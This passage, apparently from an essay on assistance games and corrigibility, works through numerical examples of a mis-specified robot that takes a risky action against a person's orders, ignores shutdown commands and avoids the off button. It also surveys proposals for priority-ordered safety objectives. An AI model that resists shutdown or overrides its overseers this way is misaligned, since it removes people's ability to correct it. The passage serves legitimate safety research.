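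If the posterior is correct, acting without asking need not be harmful. An assistant that has learned exactly how Alice weighs cost against time can book her flights without consulting her, and she benefits. The danger is that the system has learned all it can and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which describes the dispute between Russell's research centre and its critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

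*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives a numerical example. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action no matter what it infers about the person or what she orders. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, she loses 50 points. These losses lower the average result by 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points she can gain at best.

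A shutdown command that the robot is free to ignore does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey. If the designers hard-code obedience, the person can score 0.9 points on average, but only if the robot can't avoid situations where she can give the command. Rewarding the robot for shutting down is fragile too, because even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button can lead the robot to avoid it. The paper recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors.

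Better inference about the person would not have changed the outcome in this example, because the error was in the model. As with the wrong models of human choice discussed earlier, the system would be just as confident without approximation error. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats calibrated uncertainty as one of several conditions for deference. The person's decisions must also be informative, and the system must have no other way to get the same information.

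Several researchers therefore want deference not to depend on uncertainty about goals at all:

- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward function can make an agent meet all five of its criteria for accepting correction. It proposes separate objectives in strict order of priority, with safety objectives such as preserving the off switch above the task.
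- Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction the same kind of priority, so that no benefit from finishing a task can outweigh it.
- *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the AI a choice between acting and asking, and relies on learned rewards to make asking worthwhile.

If the overconfident robot in the CoinRun example gave strict priority to shutdown, it would stop when told to, whatever variance it assigned to *a − b*. But it would still act without asking, so the person would have to notice the plan and intervene in time. If the harm is immediate, as it might be for a plan with a 5% chance of losing 100 points, an off switch helps little unless the robot also waits when it should.
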